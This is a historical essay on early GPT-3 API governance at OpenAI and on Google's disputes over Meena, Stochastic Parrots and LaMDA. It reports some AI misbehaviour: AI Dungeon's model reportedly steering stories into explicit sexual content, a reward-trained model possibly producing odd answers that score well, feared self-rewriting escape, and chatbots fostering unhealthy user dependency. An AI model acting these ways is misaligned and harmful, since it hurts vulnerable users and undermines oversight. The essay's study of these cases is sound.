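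Participants thought a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results, and they widely agreed that developers should use that time to set responsible norms for the field. Even large companies took somewhat longer than that, which gave OpenAI more time to set norms than participants had feared. Huawei described a model of up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, and AI21 began selling its own model in August. OpenAI published joint deployment principles with Cohere and AI21 only in June 2022, about two years after GPT-3.

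### The departures from OpenAI

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. Their new project, which became Anthropic, would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". In his farewell to staff, Amodei thanked Altman, said he was proud of their work and spoke of a shared goal of safe AGI. OpenAI also promoted Mira Murati, who had led the API launch, to oversee research, product and partnerships together. Altman said the company's focus on safety had "never been stronger".

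Anthropic's founders did not publicly criticise OpenAI at the time, so other people offered explanations for their departure. Shevlane reports that many onlookers blamed a conflict between commercial incentives and safety, and usually cited the GPT-3 API as an example. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or because it opposed commercial products. He said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and that the disagreement was about how to do it.

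Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that some people see him as both the pioneer of the GPT-3 project and the safety-minded leader who broke away from OpenAI. Six of Anthropic's founders, including Brown, Clark and Amodei, co-wrote the 31-author GPT-3 paper, so they could hardly object to OpenAI having built the model.

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) gives a less friendly account, in which Amodei and his allies thought Altman did not take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously enough, and distrusted him partly because he had not been open about the Microsoft deal. SuperSummary's study guide to the book adds that OpenAI's safety team opposed the API because GPT-3 was good at writing code, and the team feared that such a program might rewrite itself and escape human control. Managers largely overruled the team. The guide calls Amodei the head of safety, which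 makes him sound more like an outsider than he was. According to OpenAI's own announcement, he and Ilya Sutskever had set the direction of its research together.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. According to Tech Brew, they had over 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes their account of a 2019 dispute. Before the Microsoft deal, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with the Charter's promise to help a careful rival close to AGI at the top. Altman agreed to the demands. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a clause that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, which could have made the promise impossible to keep. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the clause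 existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this.

The notes also describe a meeting some months later where Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied making the accusation. Altman told the journalists that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

Amodei's notes were written at the time, which makes them better evidence than memories, but they give only one side of the quarrel, and he now runs OpenAI's main competitor. They weaken the claim that the Microsoft deal was unimportant, though Amodei may have objected more to how Altman handled the deal than to the investment itself. They also date the breakdown in trust to a year before the API, so the sale of GPT-3 cannot have started it. In these accounts, the quarrel is about Altman's honesty and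 the control of future AGI. They give little evidence of whether those who left expected more fraud, prejudice or cheating from GPT-3 than those who stayed.

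## What OpenAI saw its customers do, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own computers, so it could see what customers did with the model. VentureBeat reported that by March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications. OpenAI had prepared mainly for people using the model to produce propaganda, but much of the trouble it met was of other kinds, and some came from people using a product roughly as its makers intended.

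### How OpenAI governed the API

At first, people who wanted to use GPT-3 joined a waiting list. OpenAI's employees supplied the first names on it, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that early users therefore tended to come from the employees' circles. Once admitted, users could type requests into the Playground, a web page with a text box, or connect GPT-3 to other software.

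Developers needed OpenAI's approval before they launched a product. Reviewers asked developers how they planned to deal with misuse and sometimes requested changes, such as requiring users to log in. After the launch, according to Shevlane, OpenAI staff might get a test account and try to make the product misbehave. By early 2022, OpenAI's guidelines ruled out political and adult applications, products that posted to social media, and use in sensitive settings such as psychiatry.

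The guidelines also covered risks that OpenAI had not raised about GPT-2, including medical diagnosis and classifying people by protected characteristics such as race. Shevlane's explanation is that developers pay most attention to risks they can do something about. OpenAI could only publish or withhold each version of GPT-2, but with the API it could approve one use of a model and refuse another.

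Each customer had a quota, which made it harder to produce spam in bulk or to train a rival model on GPT-3's answers. OpenAI also capped the length of outputs. Its staff could not read the billions of words GPT-3 generated each day, so they built *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories, to look for forbidden material. One detected political content, in case somebody used GPT-3 to write propaganda for a presidential election.

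A classifier can check a text but not where it is published. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, got a doctoral student to run his prompts through the API and posted the results online as self-help articles. One reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Porr stopped after about two weeks because he had made his point, and OpenAI had not intervened. Nothing in the articles would have triggered a filter, since the only deception was that readers thought a person had written them.

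OpenAI expected to miss some things and to correct its rules as it went. It came to call this policy *iterative deployment*, which meant releasing systems step by step and learning from how people used them. Altman argued in 2021 that nobody could make a powerful system safe "in a vacuum" and then switch it on. But withdrawing permission for a use would hurt customers who had built a business on it.

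On 18 November 2021, OpenAI ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries and credited its progress on safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Developers there could now experiment without OpenAI's approval, but it still reviewed their apps before launch. It also published nine categories of banned content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. Developers could use its content filter for free, and OpenAI released a better version in August 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use*, 2022).

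### The misuse OpenAI feared and the misuse it found

Early outside research gave OpenAI good reason to worry about propaganda. The Middlebury Institute's extremism researchers, who had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings in 2019, got access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's academic programme. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) reported that GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 at imitating extremist writing and far easier to direct. Adapting GPT-2 had taken 10 to 12 hours of computing, whereas GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt and could then keep to one ideology across different kinds of text. The researchers took their published examples from the first or second attempt rather than searching hundreds of outputs for the most alarming ones.

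They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more that somebody would build a similar model without any. Their study is good evidence that the task now required little skill. They did not test the text on readers, so the study does not show that it would have radicalised anyone. They recommended a survey to find out how believable people found it.

On 3 March 2022, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, by eight members of staff including Miles Brundage and Steven Adler. The paper reported that the company had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring mainly around misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its model for writing computer code. But people had misused GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam advertising dubious medical products and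 role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some of these uses, and had anticipated others but not expected them to be so common.

OpenAI had limited the length of outputs because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a small number of customers generate longer texts, it found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. Staff came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater risk.

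OpenAI also concluded that the standard academic tests often did not reflect the risks it was seeing. Some were too narrow, such as those that measured only gender bias in occupations, while others grouped many different problems together as "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, although customers mostly asked the model to write. The tests also omitted some kinds of output that OpenAI had found often accompanied misuse, such as erotic content. The company was therefore building its own tests and classifiers. It had also tried to measure its models' effects on society, but said those studies often "raised more questions than answers".

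In the post, OpenAI was unusually candid for a company describing its own product, admitting, for instance, that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it lacked a clear policy. But the post gives no figures for each kind of misuse, so an outsider cannot tell whether propaganda was rare or just less common than OpenAI had expected. As with GPT-2, OpenAI was also more likely to notice a crude spammer than a skilled propagandist.

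Shevlane makes the related criticism that researchers usually started from the fact that GPT-3 produces text and then worked out what harm text could do. They could instead have started from what customers were doing with the model, but OpenAI had not published a breakdown of GPT-3's uses. Some applications, such as sorting search results, hardly involved producing text.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The start-up Latitude launched it in late 2019, and it had more than a million players within six weeks. It ran on GPT-2 at first and later on GPT-3. When a reporter for Utah Business turned off its safe mode and played a princess rescuing her kingdom, the story soon became sexually graphic. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, said the company had not expected this. He explained that programmers have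 to create everything that can happen in an ordinary game, but a language model starts "with everything possible" and programmers must work out how to limit it.

In early 2021, some AI Dungeon stories were found to depict the sexual abuse of children. Accounts differ about who raised the issue. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* says that OpenAI found the stories with a new monitoring system and then asked Latitude to act. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it started the discussions with OpenAI after learning that players were publishing such stories. It also says that OpenAI changed its content policy to forbid them, which is consistent with OpenAI's later admission that it had lacked clear rules on some kinds of misuse.

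Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, described the episode in an October 2025 New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. According to one analysis he cites, more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly sexual. Players started many of these scenes, but Deepfake Watch quotes Adler as saying the scenes were "sometimes steered by the A.I. itself".

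The training data was part of the cause. Latitude, whose game had a large public audience, had fine-tuned its model on stories without screening them properly. It removed the unsafe stories and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from such material. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that it had first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered its training data less aggressively than it might have for a product.

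OpenAI gave Latitude a choice between using OpenAI's filters, which Latitude thought too strict for an adventure game, and quickly building its own. Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April 2021 without telling players. The filter blocked innocent phrases, including a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, and automatically banned some people who had done nothing wrong. Some players lost their accounts over passages that the model had written. To satisfy OpenAI, Latitude's moderators also read stories that players had thought were private. The game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6.

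Thousands of players became interested in NovelAI, a new rival that used an open model outside OpenAI's control. McGuffie and Newhouse had worried that extremists would use unregulated models, but ordinary customers annoyed by a filter could turn to them too. In August, OpenAI and Latitude agreed that when a request triggered OpenAI's filter, one of Latitude's own models would answer it. This reduced wrongful blocks, but it also moved some of the material out of OpenAI's sight without necessarily preventing it.

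Robin, from OpenAI's policy team, told Shevlane that the company had been "ahead of the curve" in monitoring political content but was "somewhat surprised" by AI Dungeon. The surprise is understandable, since OpenAI had planned for attackers, while most players were just telling stories, which the model sometimes took in directions they had not asked for. According to Adler, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models after months of debate.

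### Project December

In 2020 Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, used OpenAI's models to build Project December, a website where people could create a chatbot by describing a character and supplying a sample of how it talked. In July 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle published Jason Fagone's *The Jessica Simulation*, about Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian who had used the site to simulate his fiancée eight years after her death. Barbeau knew he was talking to a program but found comfort in the conversations.

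The article brought Rohrer many new users, and he asked OpenAI to raise his quota. As The Register reported that September, OpenAI instead wanted him to filter the output, monitor what users wrote and stop people from creating their own chatbots. Rohrer refused. He regarded the conversations as private and thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. OpenAI then ended his access.

OpenAI's demands followed from its existing rules, under which a product that let anyone generate anything was especially risky. The demands are not evidence that the company had studied how simulating the dead affects mourners. Barbeau's case would not have settled that question either, since he seems to have benefited. But after the summer of 2021, OpenAI almost certainly knew that a customer's product let people hold intimate conversations with a simulation of someone they had loved.

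### Changing the model with 80 examples

OpenAI used reviews and filters to control how people used its models, and its researchers also tried to change the model itself so that it would produce less harmful text. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tested whether a very small amount of carefully written text could do this.

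They chose eight sensitive subjects, including health, injustice, relationships and terrorism, and wrote down how the model should treat each. For example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective when discussing human appearance. They wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer wrote most of the answers from scratch, each between 40 and 340 words long. Only ten questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", dealt with subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly. The other 70 covered general topics such as science and history.

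Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on these answers. They also fine-tuned models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to check whether any well-written text would have the same effect. They then asked all the models 40 new questions. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it.

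The models trained on the 80 answers scored significantly better in every category, and the largest model improved most. Their text also scored as less toxic on an automatic tool than text from the original models or the comparison group. Only six of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the training set, so the models had apparently learned more than a few stock replies. On most standard tests of ability, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its earlier score.

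This was a promising result from a small test, but the training replaced some prejudices with others. When asked to describe women, the original models tended to mention motherhood or anatomy, or used a slur. The adjusted models used words such as "independent", but also "tomboy". Some of the smaller adjusted models still associated Muslims with terrorism.

The method also leaves open whose values the model should learn. Solaiman and Dennison based their positions on American and international human rights law and acknowledged that these would not suit every culture. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) welcomes their reliance on human judgement, but points out that the process takes labour, time and money, and that the values of the engineers, writers and raters all affect the result. Solaiman and Dennison thought the method could in theory make GPT-3 support nearly any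 position, which would mean a propagandist could use it too.

### Training on human ratings

OpenAI's other approach required far more human work. It produced InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote and rated responses, mostly to requests that customers had typed into the Playground.

The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. They then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 requests, between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers gave the researchers 36 pairwise comparisons.

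From these comparisons, the researchers trained a separate *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that a contractor prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model's predicted probability that a contractor will choose A is 50%. If A scores two points more than B, the probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

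In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 further requests, and an algorithm adjusted it to earn higher scores. The researchers lowered the score when its answers strayed too far from those of the model trained on the contractors' own writing. Without this penalty, it might have learned to produce odd answers that scored well but that no person would like. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

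Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 examples of the task, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, the InstructGPT models' answers included invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

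The results on harm were more mixed:

| Test | Result for InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Toxic text, when asked to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text, with no such request | About the same |
| Toxic text, when asked to be toxic | Much more |
| Social bias | No significant improvement |

OpenAI's researchers had put helpfulness to the user first during training, so the model usually obeyed even a harmful request. The training therefore made the model safer mainly when the user wanted it to be. The researchers planned to work on refusals later. They had also stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because this required too much guesswork about how somebody would use the answer.

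InstructGPT also succeeded commercially because it stayed on task, so customers spent less effort wording requests and got fewer false answers. In its March 2022 post, OpenAI wrote that developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, although its researchers had built it to work on the long-term problem of making AI do what people intend. The final stage of training also used only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing for the largest model, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3.

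OpenAI acknowledged that safety and profit would not always coincide. It gave the example of automated copywriting, which can help the person selling the text while making online information worse for everyone else. The contractors could not record this kind of harm, because they judged whether an individual answer was good, not what would happen if a million people published similar ones.

### What OpenAI knew about emotional attachment by spring 2022

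By September 2020, OpenAI was threatening to cut off customers whose products caused "physical, emotional, or psychological harm". Its examples were harassment, deception, radicalisation and spam, in which somebody uses the model against another person. It did not mention that users might become attached to the model.

Adler's essay is the most direct evidence that people at OpenAI understood this danger. In his account, the problem behind the 2021 ban was how strongly some users became attached to chatbots, rather than erotica as such. He writes that volatile sexual conversations could endanger people with mental health problems, and that OpenAI had no adequate tools for managing these conversations.

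When OpenAI published the ban in November 2021, it gave a different reason. It said its system could not reliably distinguish harmful adult content from acceptable content, and that it intended to allow some adult content later. The two explanations are compatible, since both concern a lack of tools, but only Adler's mentions attachment. He gave his explanation four years later, when chatbots' effects on vulnerable users had already led to lawsuits and he was criticising OpenAI's plan to lift the ban. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Altman had said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica. Adler had a reason to stress the older warning, but he was also in a good position to know why his team had supported the ban.

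The research papers cover related topics but not users' relationships with the model. Solaiman and Dennison's list of sensitive topics includes relationships, bereavement and mental health, and they wanted the model to encourage people at risk to seek help. They were concerned with what the model said about a user's relationships.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, warned that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its service for as long as possible, even if those people would rather be doing something else. OpenAI then mostly supplied models to other companies, so it could treat this as a conflict between its customers and their users. Once it ran a popular chatbot itself, it would also be tempted to keep people on its service. Companionship may also have looked like a minor use, since only 8.4% of the customer requests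 in one of the InstructGPT training sets were for chat.

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* does not mention attachment or companionship, although Adler co-wrote it and both AI Dungeon and Project December were recent. OpenAI's staff may have thought the subject less urgent than the ones they covered, or the company may have preferred not to discuss it. Either way, developers who read the post for advice would not have learned of the concern from it.

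Some of OpenAI's product safety staff therefore probably knew by the end of 2021 that a chatbot could matter to people in ways that might hurt them. Their knowledge probably came from a few striking cases, since OpenAI published no estimate of how often this happened or who was most at risk. The company banned erotica and cut off Project December, but neither measure would have helped it recognise a user who was becoming dependent on a chatbot in conversations that broke no rule. The training method for InstructGPT had the same limitation, because it rewarded one answer at a time, and most of the messages in an unhealthy attachment would look harmless to a contractor or a filter that saw them individually.

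## Google's internal disputes over its language models, 2020 to 2022

While OpenAI was learning from its customers, Google had chatbots that hardly anyone outside the company could use. Some of its researchers pushed for years to release them, but executives refused. Over the same period, Google lost both leaders of the team that had warned about such models, in disputes that became public.

### Meena

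In January 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) introduced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that Google had trained on 40 billion words from public social media conversations. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) measured how human Meena sounded. People chatted with Meena and several rivals, and raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation.

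A chatbot's score was the average of the two percentages. The researchers included the second question because a chatbot can make sense just by giving dull replies. They built a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". It made sense 70% of the time, but none of its replies were specific, so it scored 35%.

Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot. The researchers found that the better a version of Meena predicted the next word, the higher it scored. They concluded that better training of the same kind might produce human-level conversation. Google therefore had good reason by early 2020 to expect very convincing chatbots.

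Neither question was about whether a reply was offensive or dangerous. Adiwardana and Luong said they were not offering a public demonstration because of safety and bias, but that Google might release the trained model in the coming months to help other researchers. MIT Technology Review wrote that the delay was probably a good thing, and recalled Microsoft's experience with its chatbot Tay.

Meena's developers wanted to release the chatbot, if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, told The Wall Street Journal that Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. Fox Business republished the Journal's 2023 investigation as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had been through many reviews and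 that the reasons for holding it back had varied. If Nemade is right, the principles restrained Google more than their loose wording suggests, although executives still decided what met them.

### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social effects of AI. In 2020 colleagues at Google began asking the team what to consider when working with large language models. Gebru told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that she had been replying with tweets by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and that she asked Bender for a paper she could cite instead. Bender had not written one, so they wrote one together.

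*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers should stop treating ever larger models as the main route to progress. It drew on earlier findings and reported no new experiments.

Bender and colleagues began with the environmental effects of training. One earlier study had estimated that training a translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. Climate change hits poor countries first, but companies built most of the largest models for English. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or flooded parts of Sudan to suffer environmental harm from English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

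The second step concerned the training data. Some people write far more of the web than others, so even a huge collection of web pages is not a fair sample of humanity. On Reddit, the source of the links behind GPT-2's training data, 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. OpenAI then filtered much of GPT-3's data by selecting pages that resembled GPT-2's. Filters can also narrow the sample further. Another large collection left out every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex, and so probably lost many pages written by and for gay and transgender people.

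Such a collection is too large for anyone to read, and a developer who doesn't document its contents while assembling it may be unable to do so later. Bender and colleagues called this "documentation debt" and recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could afford to document. They also pointed out that a model trained on old text preserves old attitudes. Protest movements change how people talk about race or sexual harassment, but retraining a large model often enough to keep up would be very expensive.

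Third, they argued that models absorb prejudice from this data and may amplify it. People then publish the output, which other people read and later models learn from. Testing cannot find all of these faults. Automated tools for detecting abusive text sometimes rate harmless sentences as more abusive when they mention a minority, and testers have to know in advance which groups to check.

The last step in the argument of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was that people interpret text by imagining a writer who means something by it. They do the same with a model's text, although in the authors' view no one means anything by it. The authors described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probability and without reference to meaning, and called it a "stochastic parrot" (*stochastic* means governed by chance).

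A reader who thinks a mind produced the text may trust it too much, and nobody is accountable if the text is wrong. Bender and colleagues gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. They also mentioned that services could write students' term papers and that extremists could fill a message board with imaginary supporters. They concluded that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms", and urged researchers to study those harms before building such systems.

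### Replies to the argument

Google's main public objection was about energy. Jeff Dean, its head of research, complained that the paper ignored newer work on making models more efficient. Google's later figures partly support him, because they show that developers could greatly reduce emissions. Google estimated that training its LaMDA models emitted about 26 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly a twentieth of the figure for GPT-3, mainly because it used cleaner electricity. But that puts GPT-3's training at about 550 tonnes, nearly twice the figure in the example that Bender and colleagues had used. Google's figures also leave out the energy used to run a model after training.

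Developers also found that they could correct a model without documenting all its training data. OpenAI changed GPT-3's behaviour with 80 carefully written answers, and Google improved LaMDA with human ratings that amounted to less than 0.001% of its training data. These results weaken the case for limiting the size of the training data. Undocumented data is still a problem, however, because such corrections work best on faults that somebody has thought to look for.

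The claim that language models do not understand what they write is the easiest to dispute. Whether a model understands language is a different question from what it can do, as some participants in the October 2020 workshop on GPT-3 had argued. The comparison to a parrot would not have led anyone to expect GPT-3's arithmetic, and it was a poor guide to what later models could do. The warning about readers does not depend on that claim, because people can trust fluent text too much whether or not the system that wrote it understands anything.

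Google's internal reviewers also thought the paper was too bleak. Bender and colleagues discussed one benefit, better automatic captions for deaf people, and suggested that researchers might achieve it without the largest models. But they did not estimate the overall benefits of larger models, which readers would need to know to judge whether the risks were worth taking.

### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

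*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account of what followed. Dean had encouraged Gebru to think about the drawbacks of language models, and she told him about the paper in October 2020. The paper passed an internal review, and the team submitted it to a conference.

On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it, and gave her until the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, received a list of objections that he was told to read to her but not send. According to her notes, one objection was that the paper handled its subjects "casually", and another was that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems.

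Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had asked for a conversation "rather than just further orders", and that Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had complied. On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was ready. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended her employment at once, citing the message to the mailing list.

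Google says Gebru resigned, and she says it fired her. She had offered to leave on a date of her choosing, but Google set a much earlier one.

Dean told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and that its authors had not followed the approval process. But researchers usually fix missing citations by adding them, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Dean's criticism of the section on energy was reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Google demanded the paper's withdrawal.

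Some employees thought Google was protecting a technology with commercial potential. One told Simonite that resistance to research grew as the research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with teams that had closer ties to Google's products. Gebru had also criticised the company's treatment of women and black employees for two years, and she doubted that the paper was the only reason for her dismissal. The dismissal is therefore uncertain evidence of what Google thought about language models. The order to withdraw the paper is better evidence, because it came before the emails that managers objected to.

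Mitchell then wrote a program to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules and taken confidential business documents. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

By 15 December 2020 more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition condemning Gebru's dismissal. Dean later apologised for the lack of sensitivity, and Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. It also required researchers working on sensitive or commercial subjects to consult more of its lawyers and product teams.

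Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in an internal email that lawyers had already changed another paper on language models, playing down the problems it described and removing references to Google's own technology. If a Google paper from after 2020 does not mention a risk, that is therefore weak evidence that its researchers had overlooked it.

### How Google measured LaMDA

Google renamed the Meena project LaMDA and presented it in May 2021 with two recorded conversations, in which the chatbot played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. In January 2022, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, described the model in detail, including its size of up to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times that of Meena. They judged it by three main measures and used paid raters to improve and test it.

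| Measure | What raters judged | Conversations collected for training |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether a reply was sensible, specific and interesting | 6,400 |
| Safety | Whether a reply broke any of Google's safety objectives | 8,000 |
| Groundedness | Whether known sources supported a reply's factual claims | 4,000 |

Google counted a LaMDA reply as sensible, specific or interesting only if at least three of five raters agreed. It based the safety objectives on its AI Principles. It collected material for the safety training by asking people to chat normally with LaMDA, to raise sensitive subjects, or to try to make it give unsafe replies. A reply counted as safe only if at least two of three raters found that it met every objective.

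The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these ratings for its own replies. The model drafted several replies to each message and discarded any whose predicted safety was too low. It ranked the rest with the formula:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the predicted probability that raters would apply that label to the reply. A sensible but dull reply could therefore rank above a witty one that made no sense.

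Among replies that make factual claims, *groundedness* is the share supported by a known source. If 60 of 100 LaMDA replies make factual claims and 45 of those have support, its groundedness is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. A grounded reply can still be false because its source may be wrong, but the user can check the reply against the source.

To improve this score, the researchers had raters look up and correct LaMDA's claims, then trained the model to do the same with a search tool, a calculator and a translator. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, the model replaced this with a correct claim about her work in Japanese flower arrangement and added a link.

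Making LaMDA larger improved its conversation but did little for its safety. Training it on the ratings improved every measure. The finished model's replies were sensible 92.3% of the time and more interesting than the human raters' own, though Google had not paid the raters to write interesting replies. Its replies still scored well below the raters' on safety, and below those of raters with a search tool on groundedness. Known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made factual claims. When the researchers had LaMDA play Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, about 30% of its replies included facts that raters could not trace to a source.

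Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their safety work. Their safety objectives suited American society, and young adults were overrepresented among the raters. Most testers found common faults but missed rare ones. The safety score also did not measure slow harms, such as a user "developing a dependency relation" with the chatbot. Google described this risk two months before OpenAI published its lessons from GPT-3, which did not mention it.

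The researchers also warned that people tend to treat a humanlike system as a person even when they know it isn't one, and may confide in it when it seems to confide in them. Someone could use such a system to deceive or manipulate people, or to imitate a particular person. Google did not test how often any of this happened, and its raters, like OpenAI's, judged one reply at a time.

The critics' work had some influence on these warnings, or at least on the people who wrote them. The LaMDA paper cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" on bias. In slides from a talk of the same title, Bender (2022) named Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as her collaborators on the Stochastic Parrots paper, although its published list of authors omits them. All three also co-wrote the LaMDA paper.

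### Blake Lemoine's claim

In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, believed LaMDA was sentient. "I know a person when I talk to it," he said. He published a conversation in which LaMDA claimed to have "feelings and emotions" (Fortune, 2023). Google said his claims had no merit, put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and fired him in July.

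Most AI researchers who commented rejected the claim that LaMDA was sentient. Fortune (2022) quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, who called it nonsense, and David Pfau of DeepMind, who compared it to the belief that cameras steal people's souls. The transcript was very weak evidence of sentience because Google had trained LaMDA on human conversation, in which people often mention their feelings, so the model would probably have produced sentences about feelings whether or not it had any.

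Google's tests were not designed to catch such statements. Thoppilan and colleagues had left LaMDA's claims about an invented character out of the groundedness score, so that the model could say it had baked three cakes last week without a source. A claim to have feelings seems to fall under the same exception.

A few days after the story appeared, Gebru and Mitchell (2022) wrote in *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, published in The Washington Post, that they had predicted exactly this. Their earlier paper had described how readers imagine a mind behind fluent text, though it had not mentioned sentience. Lemoine is a striking example because he worked on AI professionally, but one engineer's response is weak evidence of how the public would react. Google's own researchers had made a similar prediction five months earlier, so the possibility can hardly have surprised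 the company.

Gebru and Mitchell added that calling a product sentient makes its faults look like the acts of an independent being and takes attention away from the company that built it. They also accused AI companies of encouraging the confusion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who had dismissed Lemoine's claim, had recently compared LaMDA to an "artificial cerebral cortex" in The Economist.

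After his dismissal, Lemoine shifted his focus to bias, saying that LaMDA was prejudiced against some races and religions and that its developers did not see such problems (Fortune, 2022). The LaMDA paper had discussed bias at length, but Google had released so little of the model that outsiders could not check how biased the model was.

### The push to release a chatbot

Daniel De Freitas had started Meena as a side project, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, joined him to work on LaMDA. According to Fox Business, they told colleagues that chatbots would change how people searched the internet. They asked Google to let outside researchers use their chatbot and to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. They later asked Google to offer a public demonstration.

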